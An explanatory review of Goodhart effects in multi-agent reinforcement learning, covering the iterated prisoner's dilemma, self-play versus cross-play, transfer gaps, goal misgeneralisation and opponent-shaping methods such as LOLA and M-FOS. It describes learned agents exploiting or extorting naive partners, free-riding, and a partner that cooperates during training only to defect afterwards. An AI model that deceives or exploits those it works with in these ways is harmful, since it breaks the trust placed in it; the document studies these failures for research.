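# Goodhart effects in multi-agent training: does cooperation learned with one partner transfer to others?

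## Games, learning agents and new partners

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, or agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent trains with particular partners, but its designers usually want it to work with others, such as a human or another firm's car. The return (total reward) it earns with its training partners is then a proxy for the return it would earn with partners in general. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become unreliable once people optimise for it.

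A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation the agent can observe. In most modern systems the policy is a neural network, and learning adjusts the network's weights. After each action the agent receives a number called the reward. The return is the sum of rewards over a game, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less. Reinforcement learning changes the policy to raise the expected return. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) calls the other agents in the game "co-players". Many papers call them "partners" or "opponents", but these words don't necessarily imply friendliness or hostility.

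When the co-players' policies are fixed, an agent's best response is the policy that earns the most against them. If every agent's policy is a best response to all the others, no agent can gain by changing alone, and the policies form a Nash equilibrium. An equilibrium can still be very bad for everyone in it, as Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) stress in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*.

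### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* gives the most common payoffs in the literature as 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if not), so two players who reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round.

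In the iterated game, the same two players meet repeatedly and can respond to each other's past moves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025) sets out the backward induction argument that players who know which round is last will defect in every round. In the last round, neither player's move can affect later play, so both defect. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they defect there too, and so on back to the start. For this reason, most researchers let the game continue after each round with some fixed probability, or discount later payoffs, which is mathematically much the same.

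Four strategies recur in the literature. Always-cooperate and always-defect ignore the other player's moves. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects, then defects for the rest of the game. The table gives the total that the strategy on the left earns over ten rounds.

| | with always-cooperate | with always-defect | with tit-for-tat | with grim trigger |
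|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Always-defect | 50 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 30 | 30 |
| Grim trigger | 30 | 9 | 30 | 30 |

No row is best in every column. Always-defect is the best response to always-cooperate but does badly with tit-for-tat. The three cooperative strategies earn the same with one another, and an observer who watched only those games could not tell them apart. They differ in how they respond to a defection. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the pair falls into alternating retaliation and earns 2.5 a round on average. After the same accident, two grim-trigger players soon drop to 1 a round and stay there.

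Whether cooperation is a best response also depends on how likely another round is. Defecting against grim trigger gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later round, so it gives no advantage once the chance of continuing reaches one half. Tit-for-tat is more lenient, because a player can defect, cooperate through one round of punishment, and return to mutual cooperation. This gains 2 now and loses 3 in the next round, so cooperating throughout is a best response to tit-for-tat only when the chance of another round is at least two thirds. Two tit-for-tat players are then in equilibrium, each scoring 3 a round. Two always-defect players are also in equilibrium, each scoring 1 a round, and there are infinitely many other equilibria. Game theory alone does not determine which of them a pair of learners will reach.

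Tit-for-tat became famous by winning two computer tournaments of submitted strategies, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in the early 1980s. Anniversary tournaments followed in 2004 and 2005, and in the one closest to Axelrod's design, tit-for-tat came fourteenth out of fifty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The designer of the winning entry had guessed which strategies other people would submit and built a program to identify them in the first six rounds. The program could not recognise unconditional cooperators and so never exploited them, but this barely lowered its score because few had entered. If many had entered, a different program might well have won.

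### Dilemmas and coordination problems

The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest social dilemma. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) lists three conditions for a social dilemma: the group does better when an agent cooperates than when it defects, each agent may do better by defecting, and all agents prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The group does better when the sum of everyone's rewards is higher. In the game above, that sum is 2 when both defect, 5 when one cooperates and 6 when both do.

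A game of pure coordination has no such temptation, because the players share a single reward. Coordination is difficult because several solutions are equally good. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, mention the choice between driving on the left and on the right. Either works if everyone does it, and nothing in the problem favours either side. A settled choice of this kind is called a convention.

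Cooperation fails to carry over to a new partner for different reasons in coordination games and social dilemmas. In a coordination game, the partners may have learned incompatible conventions. A driver trained to keep left and one trained to keep right will crash when they meet, though either convention works if both drivers follow it. Neither driver gains from the crash, and punishing the other would not help. In a social dilemma, two agents may predict each other's moves exactly and still do badly because one of them gains by defecting. An agent can also be so guarded that it defects against a new partner who would have cooperated.

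Some games, such as the stag hunt, fall between these cases. Two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag. A hunter who hunts hare gets 3 regardless of what the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium because either hunter would do worse by switching to hare. But a hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt either animal expects 2 from stag and 3 from hare, so hare is the better choice. An agent whose training partners hunted stag half the time would learn to hunt hare. If its policy ignored who its partner was, it would keep hunting hare even with a partner who always hunted stag.

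### Two learners at once

In an ordinary reinforcement-learning run the agent plays a batch of games with its current policy, estimates which small changes to its weights would have raised its return, makes those changes and plays again. With two learners, both do this at the same time. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, give the usual formal version of a naive learner. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the two agents' weights and V₁(θ₁, θ₂) for the first agent's expected return. At each step the first agent moves to

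θ₁ + δ ∇V₁(θ₁, θ₂),

where the gradient ∇ is taken with respect to θ₁ only and δ is the step size. In words, it takes a small step in whatever direction most improves its own return, on the assumption that the co-player will stay as it is. The co-player is meanwhile doing the same, so the assumption is false at every step.

Two naive learners in the iterated prisoner's dilemma usually end in mutual defection. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) show why in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, using a slightly simplified game in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by a larger amount b. They describe a strategy by the probability p of cooperating after the other player has cooperated and the probability q of cooperating after it has defected. Always-cooperate is (1, 1), always-defect is (0, 0) and tit-for-tat is (1, 0). The difference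 r = p − q measures how strongly a player responds to the other's last move. If an agent cooperates a little more often, it loses c for each extra act of cooperation, and in the long run its co-player returns r extra acts, each worth b, where r is the co-player's. Cooperating more therefore raises the agent's payoff only if the co-player's r is greater than c/b.

An untrained co-player is unlikely to meet that condition. Suppose the benefit is twice the cost, so that r must exceed one half. If p and q start as random numbers between 0 and 1, r is zero on average and exceeds one half only one time in eight. Most learners therefore start by moving towards less cooperation. Once q has fallen to about zero, r is about equal to p, and any further drop in p gives the other learner even less reason to cooperate.

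Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of naive learners on the iterated prisoner's dilemma in fifty separate runs. Each player received −1 per step for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. By the end of training, the learners averaged −1.98 per step, so they were defecting almost all the time.

Such learners usually end up defecting, but the outcome depends on details of the learning process. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated a population of 2,500 of them, each playing all the others. When all of them learned at the same speed, the population converged on always-defect. When the speeds varied widely, it converged on a generous form of tit-for-tat that forgives some defections, with payoffs close to the best possible. The slow learners were still reciprocating strongly when everyone had stopped forgiving, and that was enough to move the rest toward cooperation. Q-learning, which estimates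 the value of each action in each situation and mostly picks the highest, can also lead to cooperation. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that two Q-learners can arrive at Pavlov, a cooperative strategy that repeats its last move after a good payoff and switches after a bad one.

The second difficulty with several learners is that each one's environment includes the others, so it keeps changing as they learn. Suppose the co-player at first cooperates half the time, whatever the agent does. Defecting then earns 3 a round on average and cooperating 1.5, so the agent learns to defect. The co-player learns to defect too, and soon defecting earns 1. The agent's policy has not got worse, but the co-player has changed since the agent learned it. Meulemans and colleagues add that an agent's own actions influence how its co-players change,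 since those actions are part of what the co-players learn from. A naive learner ignores this influence, while opponent shaping uses it deliberately. *Cooperative Agents*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's online curriculum, describes the shaping agent as looking for a best response to the co-player's learning algorithm instead of to its current policy.

### Training partners and held-out partners

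The easiest way to give an agent a training partner is to have it play with itself. In self-play, one learning process supplies the policies for both sides of the game, and the self-play score is the return the resulting team earns. The method has produced superhuman programs for competitive games such as chess, Go and poker. In cooperative games, according to *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), it often produces arbitrary conventions that work only among agents trained together.

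Cross-play tests for this by pairing agents from separate training runs. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* The researcher trains the same algorithm several times with different random seeds (the numbers that determine a run's chance events), then records the score for every pairing of runs in a square table. The average along the diagonal, where each run is paired with itself, is the self-play score. The average of the other cells is the cross-play score, and a large gap between the two indicates that the agents rely on conventions specific to their own run. In the driving example, where agents score 1 point for choosing the same side, every run scores 1 with itself. If each run is equally likely to settle on left or right, two different runs score one half on average.

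A held-out partner is any co-player the agent never met in training. The mildest case is an agent trained with the same algorithm from another seed. Wolski and colleagues also varied the details of the code, as independent teams would. In a cooperative card game called Yokai, agents from the same implementation scored 4.89 together and agents from different implementations scored 4.85, which is no real difference. However, they tested only one game and one training method, and that method was designed for play with unfamiliar partners. Partners trained by a different algorithm are a harder test. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) reports cross-play within and across algorithms separately for that reason. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) adds a score with 40 partners trained by ordinary self-play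 methods, which had not prepared them for unfamiliar partners. A high cross-play score within one algorithm is weak evidence of how an agent will do with partners like those, or with people.

How well an agent does with a new partner also depends on what the score measures. The agent can earn little for itself, belong to a pair that earns little in total, or be open to exploitation, and in a social dilemma it can do badly on one of these measures and well on another. In the same ten-round game, always-cooperate earns nothing against always-defect, yet the pair earns 50 points out of a possible 60. Tit-for-tat earns 9 against always-defect, and the pair earns only 23. The first pair's joint total is much higher because always-defect exploits always-cooperate in every round.

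Exploitability needs a separate test, because playing with a friendly partner will not reveal it. The tester freezes the agent, trains a new co-player against it, and measures how much that co-player can gain at the agent's expense. In a game known to last ten rounds, a co-player trained against always-cooperate would score 50 and leave the agent with 0. Against tit-for-tat, the co-player's best option would be to cooperate until the last round and then defect, scoring 32 to tit-for-tat's 27. Both strategies would score 30 with a cooperative stranger, so that pairing would not show the difference between them.

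Powers and Shoham (2004) drew a similar distinction in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*. They required a learner to come close to the best-response payoff against a chosen class of opponents, and to average at least its security level against all others. The security level is the highest payoff a learner can guarantee itself whatever its opponents do. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1 a round, so a learner that always defects would meet the second requirement while giving up every chance of cooperation. Powers and Shoham also required a nearly optimal payoff in self-play. Du and colleagues ask for a comparable combination with strangers, in which an agent reciprocates cooperation with like-minded partners and is robust to others' attempts to exploit it. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes this robustness as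 ceasing to cooperate once there is evidence that the other agent is uncooperative.

Most of this does not apply in a game of pure coordination, because the players share one reward. The agent's return and the pair's return are the same number, and a partner cannot gain by making the agent lose. One cross-play score is then enough to answer all three questions for a given partner, which is not true in a social dilemma.

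## Return with the training partner as a proxy

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation breaks the statistical link between a goal and its proxy. Here the proxy is the return with training partners, and the goal is a high return with new ones.

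### The transfer gap

Write π for the agent's policy and P for a probability distribution over partners. J(π; P) is the return that π earns on average with a partner drawn at random from P. The transfer gap is the difference between training and testing:

gap(π) = J(π; P_train) − J(π; P_test).

The gap cannot be large if the two distributions are similar. Suppose 90% of training partners play tit-for-tat and 10% always defect, while in the test the shares are 70% and 30%. The total variation distance between two distributions is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other, which here is 0.2. The other 0.8 contributes equally to both averages and cancels out. Moving a fifth of the probability can change the average by at most a fifth of the difference between the highest and lowest possible returns. In general,

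|gap(π)| ≤ (highest return − lowest return) × TV(P_train, P_test),

where TV is the total variation distance. Over ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, returns range from 0 to 50, so the gap in this example is at most 10 points. Always-cooperate earns 30 with tit-for-tat and nothing with always-defect, so its average would fall from 27 to 21.

If the agent trained with a single partner who is absent from the test, the distance is 1 and the bound gives no information. It only limits the gap to 50 points, which already follows from the rules of the game. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) applies the same inequality to altered versions of a model's inputs, and notes that the distance can be 1 whenever training uses a finite pool and the test draws from a continuous range. The distance is usually 1 for neural-network partners too, even if they behave almost identically,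 because two training runs almost never end with identical weights.

Comparing what the partners do is more useful. If a new partner departs from the training partner's behaviour at most 1% of the time in any situation, the two have at most a 10% chance of playing differently at some point in ten rounds, and the gap in return is at most about 5 points. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* uses a related measure, the probability that an agent's training partner and test partner would take the same action when playing with that agent. Cross-play scores rose almost linearly with this probability. However, the measure depends on the agent as well as the partners. Tit-for-tat and always-cooperate play identically with an agent that never defects, but very differently with one that does.

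In *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, MacQueen and Wright (2023) use a worst-case version of the gap, which they call vulnerability. It is the training return minus the lowest return the agent could get with any partner from a chosen set. If the set contains every possible partner, always-cooperate has a vulnerability of 30 after training with tit-for-tat, and tit-for-tat has a vulnerability of 21.

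A small gap does not mean that an agent is good. Always-defect earns 14 with tit-for-tat and 10 with another always-defect, a gap of only 4. A large gap may be due to the new partner rather than the agent. Tit-for-tat has a gap of 21, but it earns 9 against always-defect, 1 point less than the maximum of 10 that any policy can earn. Always-cooperate falls 10 points short of that maximum. It therefore helps to report the gap together with what a best response to the new partner would have earned.

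### Three policies with the same training return

Suppose an agent trains over ten rounds with a tit-for-tat partner and learns one of three cooperative policies. The table gives each policy's return with that partner and with two held-out partners, one that always defects and one that plays tit-for-tat but defects once by mistake, in round 3.

| Agent's policy | Tit-for-tat (training) | Always-defect | Tit-for-tat with one mistake |
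|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 30 | 0 | 27 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 26 |
| Grim trigger | 30 | 9 | 17 |

Always-cooperate ignores the mistake and loses 3 points. A tit-for-tat agent and its partner take turns defecting until the end. Grim trigger defects from round 4 on, earning 5 points once and then 1 point in each of the last six rounds.

Always-cooperate is therefore the worst of the three with one new partner and the best with the other. All three policies earn a training return of 30, so optimising that return cannot favour one over another. An agent that can count rounds could raise its return to 32 by defecting in round 10, but it could do this with any of the three policies. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general case, in which two settings of a network's weights do equally well in training but differently in the test. Which setting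 training produces depends on the learning method's built-in tendencies and on chance, such as the random initial weights. Here, the training partner never defects first, so the return does not favour any particular response to defection.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which a proxy can come apart from a goal, and each can happen with partners.

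Regressional Goodhart occurs when selecting for a high score also selects for luck. Suppose a developer trains a hundred policies, scores each with the same five partners and keeps the best. The winner is probably both good in general and lucky in how well it suits those five partners. If general ability and luck vary by the same amount and both follow a bell curve, a policy that scores 6 points above average with the five partners can be expected to score 3 points above average with others. Scoring with more partners reduces the luck but doesn't eliminate it.

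Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a system into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens it to extrapolating beyond the data. Two simulated cooks who train together will at first learn skills that help with any partner, such as how to make soup. With more training, they may perfect a routine in which every plate is always on the same counter. A partner who puts a plate elsewhere then leaves them in a situation they have never seen. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) reports this happening when people played with trained agents in Overcooked, a cooking game often used to test cooperation. When the human left plates on several counters, some agents stood in a corner or kept picking up and putting down the same onion.

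In causal Goodhart, optimising changes what the proxy depends on. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who plans windmills from a model of wind speeds and builds so many that the wind changes. Similarly, an agent can change a co-player that is also learning. Its return may rise because the co-player has adjusted to it, without the agent getting better at cooperating. In a game with a shared reward, for instance, one agent may free-ride, doing less and less while the other makes up the difference. Two free-riders from different training runs would get very little done together. Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, attribute failures with new partners partly to this kind of free-riding.

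Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with different aims. For example, a rival who learns that an agent never retaliates can pair it with a partner that always defects.

Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, extends the scheme to five failures that need several agents. He traces them to agents' incomplete models of one another. Coordination failure and accidental steering can happen without a hostile party, while the other three involve an opponent that exploits a victim:

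- Coordination failure is a clash between agents whose goals are compatible, like the two drivers who learned to keep to different sides of the road.
- Accidental steering happens when agents jointly push a system somewhere that at least one of them did not anticipate. Manheim's example is a pair of pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other until an ordinary biology book cost tens of millions of dollars. With a competitor whose price stayed fixed, neither program could have started such a spiral.
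- Adversarial optimisation is the case of the rival above, who understands the agent better than the agent understands the rival.
- Input spoofing means feeding an agent false evidence. A partner could cooperate throughout training so that the agent learns to trust it, and defect afterwards.
- Goal co-option means tampering with an agent's reward or the computer it runs on. This is a problem of computer security and has little to do with the choice of partners.

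Manheim also suspects that self-play makes some errors worse. If an agent misunderstands the game, its copies share the mistake, and their behaviour may confirm it.

### An agent that learned to follow its partner

Shah and colleagues report an early case in which an agent learned to follow its training partner instead of doing the task. The agent came from *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), in which the Cultural General Intelligence Team tried to build agents that could learn from a demonstration on the spot. It moved around a simulated landscape with obstacles and several coloured spheres, which it had to visit in a particular repeating order. It got +1 for entering the right sphere and −1 for entering a wrong one. The order was hidden from the agent and changed from game to game. With five spheres, a random guess at the whole order would be right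 one time in twelve.

Many training games also included a bot that visited the spheres in the correct order. The agent received reward only for its own visits, not for following the bot. It was also trained to predict where the bot was, which encouraged it to pay attention to the bot. The bot sometimes disappeared partway through a game, so the agent also had to remember the route. It learned to follow the bot and to continue alone once the bot had gone.

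Shah and colleagues then paired the trained agent with an "anti-expert", a bot that always went to a wrong sphere next. They ran 100 games with each type of bot, on maps with five spheres. The agent followed the anti-expert, collecting penalty after penalty, and did far worse than random movement. It could observe its own past rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice the problem and start exploring for itself. It had also kept its skills, since it still found its way around the obstacles. When the researchers instead flipped its view upside down, it got stuck and lost much less reward.

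With the expert, following the partner and visiting the spheres in order are the same behaviour, so the training return could not distinguish them. The experiment tested only one agent, and the anti-expert is an extreme case, so it is weak evidence about how often such failures occur. However, Shah and colleagues found this behaviour in an existing system, whereas they designed several of their other examples to produce a failure. The agent's developers suggested training with a wider range of bots. Shah and colleagues tried the equivalent in CoinRun, a single-player game in which the coin was always at the end of the level and agents had learned to run there instead of collecting the coin. Varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough to make agents go for the coin wherever it was.

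### Goodhart's law or distribution shift

The agent in this experiment got points for exactly what its designers wanted, and it would have done well if the new partner had resembled the old one. Shah and colleagues call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation, and distinguish it from specification gaming, where the reward itself is flawed. One could object that failures with new partners are ordinary distribution shift, where test conditions differ from training conditions, and that Goodhart's law is the wrong name for them.

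Most work on Goodhart's law in reinforcement learning concerns flawed rewards. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) optimised policies for a proxy reward in small simulated environments and tracked the true reward as they increased the optimisation pressure. In 19.3% of about 30,000 cases, the true reward began to fall while the proxy kept rising. Their explanation assumes that both rewards apply in the same environment. It does not directly cover a change of partner, because a new partner changes the effects of the agent's actions.

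The same test is still useful. If further training with one partner lowers an agent's return with others, optimisation is causing the damage. Suppose an agent cooperates with probability p in every round and trains with always-cooperate. Over ten rounds it earns 50 − 20p with this partner, and would earn 14 + 25p − 9p² with tit-for-tat. Training therefore lowers p. As p falls from one half to zero, the return with always-cooperate rises from 40 to 50, and the return with tit-for-tat falls from about 24 to 14. The reward is correct throughout, yet every improvement in training makes the agent worse with tit-for-tat. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call a Goodhart effect strong when over-optimising is harmful and weak when it is merely useless. The driving example shows a weak effect, because training together does not change how well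 two drivers do, on average, with drivers from other runs.

By this test, some failures with new partners are only distribution shift. For example, an agent that always cooperates gets nothing against a partner that always defects, whether the agent learned to cooperate or was programmed to.

Goodhart's law is also relevant because optimisation itself creates part of the distribution shift in self-play. The partner changes whenever the agent does, so separate runs can start with similar, nearly random partners and end with very different ones. In ordinary distribution shift, training does not affect the data. For example, training an image classifier only on daylight photographs does not change the photographs.

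Gessler and colleagues tried to measure how much of the problem in Overcooked comes from unfamiliar situations alone. They trained ten agents in self-play on each of five kitchen layouts, then repeated the training with games that began from situations recorded when different agents played together. Each agent still trained only with itself, so no two agents could develop a shared convention. The difference between self-play and cross-play scores fell from 61 points to 8 in one layout, and from 104 to 44 and 118 to 71 in two others. Much of the gap therefore came from inexperience with certain situations, which broader training can fix. In a new version of the game, where each cook lacks some information that the other has, experience of more situations was not enough.

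Training with exactly the partners the agent will meet is not always best either. *The Indoor-Training Effect* (2024) compared agents trained on a modified Atari game with agents trained on the original, and tested both on the modified one. In several cases the agents trained on the original did better, including when the modification changed how the ghosts in Pac-Man behaved. Learning algorithms often fail to find the best policy for the conditions they train in, so an agent can sometimes learn more from easier co-players.

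### Co-players that adapt

Some people argue that multi-agent training prevents Goodhart effects. A fixed measure has fixed weaknesses, which an optimiser will eventually find. If the agent's score instead depends on opponents that keep learning, any trick it finds will stop working once they learn to counter it, so training would keep only policies that work against many responses.

The argument is strongest in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In equilibrium, the opponent plays a best response, which is also the response that hurts the agent most. MacQueen and Wright explain that the agent's equilibrium strategy therefore guarantees at least its training return against any opponent, so its vulnerability is zero.

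In a cooperative game with a shared reward, the same reasoning gives the opposite result, because the training partner's best response is the one that helps the agent most. Once the pair is in equilibrium, any new partner will do equally well or worse, so the transfer gap can never be negative. The incentive to find weaknesses also disappears. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, point out that a self-play agent in a zero-sum game keeps meeting new challenges because each side gains by exploiting the other. Two cooperating agents that have found one solution have no reason to try another. A developer could add an adversary, but it can refuse to do its part, and often no policy can make up for that.

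Even in zero-sum games, the guarantee applies only if training reaches an equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that an agent that always trains against its latest version keeps cycling through strategies in this game. The guarantee can also fail when there is a third player. MacQueen and Wright describe a game in which two players can attack each other or a third, who can defend or relax. The two attacking each other while the third relaxes is an equilibrium, because an attacker who switched targets would gain nothing overall. But the third player loses heavily if it later meets two opponents who both attack it.

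Cooperation learned in self-play sometimes carries over to new partners. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, trained language models in self-play on a negotiation game whose rewards they could make cooperative, competitive or mixed. The models' scores with copies of themselves rose 14- to 17-fold. With human partners, they scored 2.5 to 6 times as much as they had before self-play, in both the cooperative and competitive settings. The models had already learned from human writing, which probably gave them many conventions in common with their human partners.

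## How an agent learns to cooperate by shaping its partner's learning

In opponent shaping, an agent acts to influence what its partner learns. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) divides the methods into two families. In the first, the designer writes the partner's learning step into the agent's update. In the second, the agent finds out by trial and error how its behaviour changes what a partner learns. Both work only if the partner learns roughly as expected, so they may fail with a new partner that learns differently.

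### LOLA

Foerster and colleagues introduced opponent shaping with a method named Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA. A naive learner tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its return with the partner as it is now. A LOLA agent tries to raise its return with the partner as it will be after one more naive learning step:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂).

Here V₂ is the partner's return, η is the partner's step size, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ are gradients with respect to the agent's and the partner's weights. The step Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, because the agent's behaviour determines what pays for the partner. Earlier methods also predicted the partner's next policy, but only to prepare a best response to it. LOLA differentiates through the step, which means that it calculates how a change in the agent's weights would change what the partner learns. For small steps, the agent's update is

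θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The first term after θ₁ is the naive learner's update. In the second term, ∇₂V₁ measures how much the agent would gain from each change in the partner's weights, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the agent's weights affect the partner's incentive to make that change. The product is large when the agent can give the partner a reason to do something that benefits the agent.

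Wolfe and Plotkin's simplified game, in which cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2, shows why this leads towards tit-for-tat. The agent cooperates with probability p after the partner has cooperated and with probability q after the partner has defected. The partner cooperates with probability g in every round, and learning changes only g. Each extra act of cooperation by the partner leads, on average, to p − q more by the agent, so the partner's return changes with g at the rate 2(p − q) − 1, and the agent's at the rate 2 − (p − q).

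Suppose p, q and g all start at one half. The partner's rate is then −1, so it is about to cooperate less. A naive agent would lower p and q equally, with a gradient of −0.5 for each, because this partner does not respond to its moves within a game. The agent gains 2 per unit of g, and the partner's incentive to cooperate rises by 2 per unit of p and falls by 2 per unit of q. The shaping term therefore adds 4η to the gradient for p and subtracts 4η from the gradient for q, giving −0.5 + 4η and −0.5 − 4η. If η is greater than one eighth, p rises and q falls, which moves the agent towards tit-for-tat (p = 1, q = 0). Once p − q exceeds one half, the partner's own gradient turns positive and it starts to cooperate more.

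The reward for reciprocating comes entirely from the partner's next learning step. If the partner never learned, the shaping term would only push the agent away from its best response, which in this example is to defect.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on the same iterated prisoner's dilemma as their naive learners. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and its partner −3. When the gradients were calculated exactly, pairs of LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for pairs of naive learners, and averaged −1.06 per step. With gradients estimated from sampled games, LOLA pairs played tit-for-tat 66% of the time and averaged −1.17. When a LOLA agent trained with a naive learner, both did better than two naive learners would, but the LOLA agent scored higher (−1.28) than its partner (−1.54).

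The original LOLA paper also included a round-robin tournament against older algorithms, such as two forms of Q-learning and a method that learns faster when it is losing. None of these was designed to shape its partner's learning. LOLA had the highest average return in the prisoner's dilemma and finished around the middle in Matching Pennies. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a newer tournament in which most entrants were designed to shape their partners' learning, and a version of LOLA still came second of nine in the prisoner's dilemma.

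LOLA's formula requires the partner's weights, rewards and step size. An agent rarely knows another agent's weights, so Foerster and colleagues also tried fitting a model of the partner to its observed moves. They tested both versions in the Coin Game, where two players collect red and blue coins on a small grid. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. When LOLA agents had access to each other's weights, about 80% of the coins they took were their own colour. With fitted models, about 60% were, which is not far above the 50% expected if players take every coin they can reach.

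The formula also models the partner as a naive learner, which is wrong whenever two LOLA agents meet. A second-order agent corrects for this by anticipating a LOLA step instead of a naive one. In the prisoner's dilemma, it earned −1.17 against an ordinary LOLA agent, less than the −1.04 that two ordinary LOLA agents each earned together. Foerster and colleagues took this as a sign that LOLA is hard to exploit, though they had tried only gradient-based ways of exploiting it.

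Another weakness of LOLA is that it can give very different updates to two networks that behave identically but have different weights. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) fixed this by penalising changes in behaviour instead of changes in weights, both in the agent's own update and in the update it imagines its partner making. When the policies were neural networks that could remember the whole game, LOLA agents often learned to always defect, while agents trained with the new method, POLA, learned to reciprocate much more reliably.

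### M-FOS

LOLA anticipates a single learning step. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, wanted an agent that would plan over the partner's whole course of learning. Their method, M-FOS, treats that course as a game in its own right, the meta-game, in which each move is a complete episode of the ordinary game. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma it works as follows:

1. Both players start with random policies.
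2. They play an episode, and the agent receives its return as the reward for that move of the meta-game.
3. The partner updates its policy by its own learning rule.
4. The agent's meta-policy, a neural network, takes in both players' last policies and outputs the agent's policy for the next episode.
5. After 100 such episodes, an ordinary reinforcement-learning or evolutionary method adjusts the meta-policy to raise the total return, and the process starts again with new random policies.

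A policy that remembers only the previous round consists of five probabilities, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round, so the network can output it directly. M-FOS doesn't need a formula for how the partner learns. It can also get lower rewards in early episodes if that changes the partner in a way that leads to higher rewards later.

With naive learners, this produced exploitation. The M-FOS agent averaged −0.51 and the naive learner −2.14, so the agent did better than under mutual cooperation and its partner did worse than under mutual defection. Lu and colleagues found that the agent first played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating. It then alternated between defection and something close to extortion, a strategy that makes cooperation the partner's best reply but gives the agent most of the gain. A naive learner changes its policy only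 a little after each episode, so it kept cooperating for some time while the agent defected. The agent therefore earned a high return with its training partner while learning very little about cooperating.

To get cooperation, Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS agents with each other, which they call meta-self-play. Two agents that each learn a meta-policy are still independent learners, only one level up, and their training is just as unstable. The researchers therefore paired each agent only with naive learners at first, then gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents. The resulting pairs played mostly tit-for-tat and averaged −1.01. The pattern was similar in the Coin Game, where M-FOS scored 44 points to an ordinary learner's −25, while two M-FOS agents trained together scored about 21 each.

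Lee and colleagues reproduced the main prisoner's dilemma result and compared the two kinds of training. Copies of an M-FOS agent trained only with naive learners did slightly worse together than two naive learners. Agents trained with the gradual schedule scored 2.99 out of a possible 3 per round. M-FOS can therefore produce an exploiter or a cooperator, depending on its training partners.

M-FOS does not explicitly model the partner's learning rule, but its meta-policy is fitted to the rule used by its partner in training, including how fast that rule learns. In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS also observes the partner's exact policy after every episode. Later shaping methods, such as Shaper and COALA-PG, use only the agent's own history.

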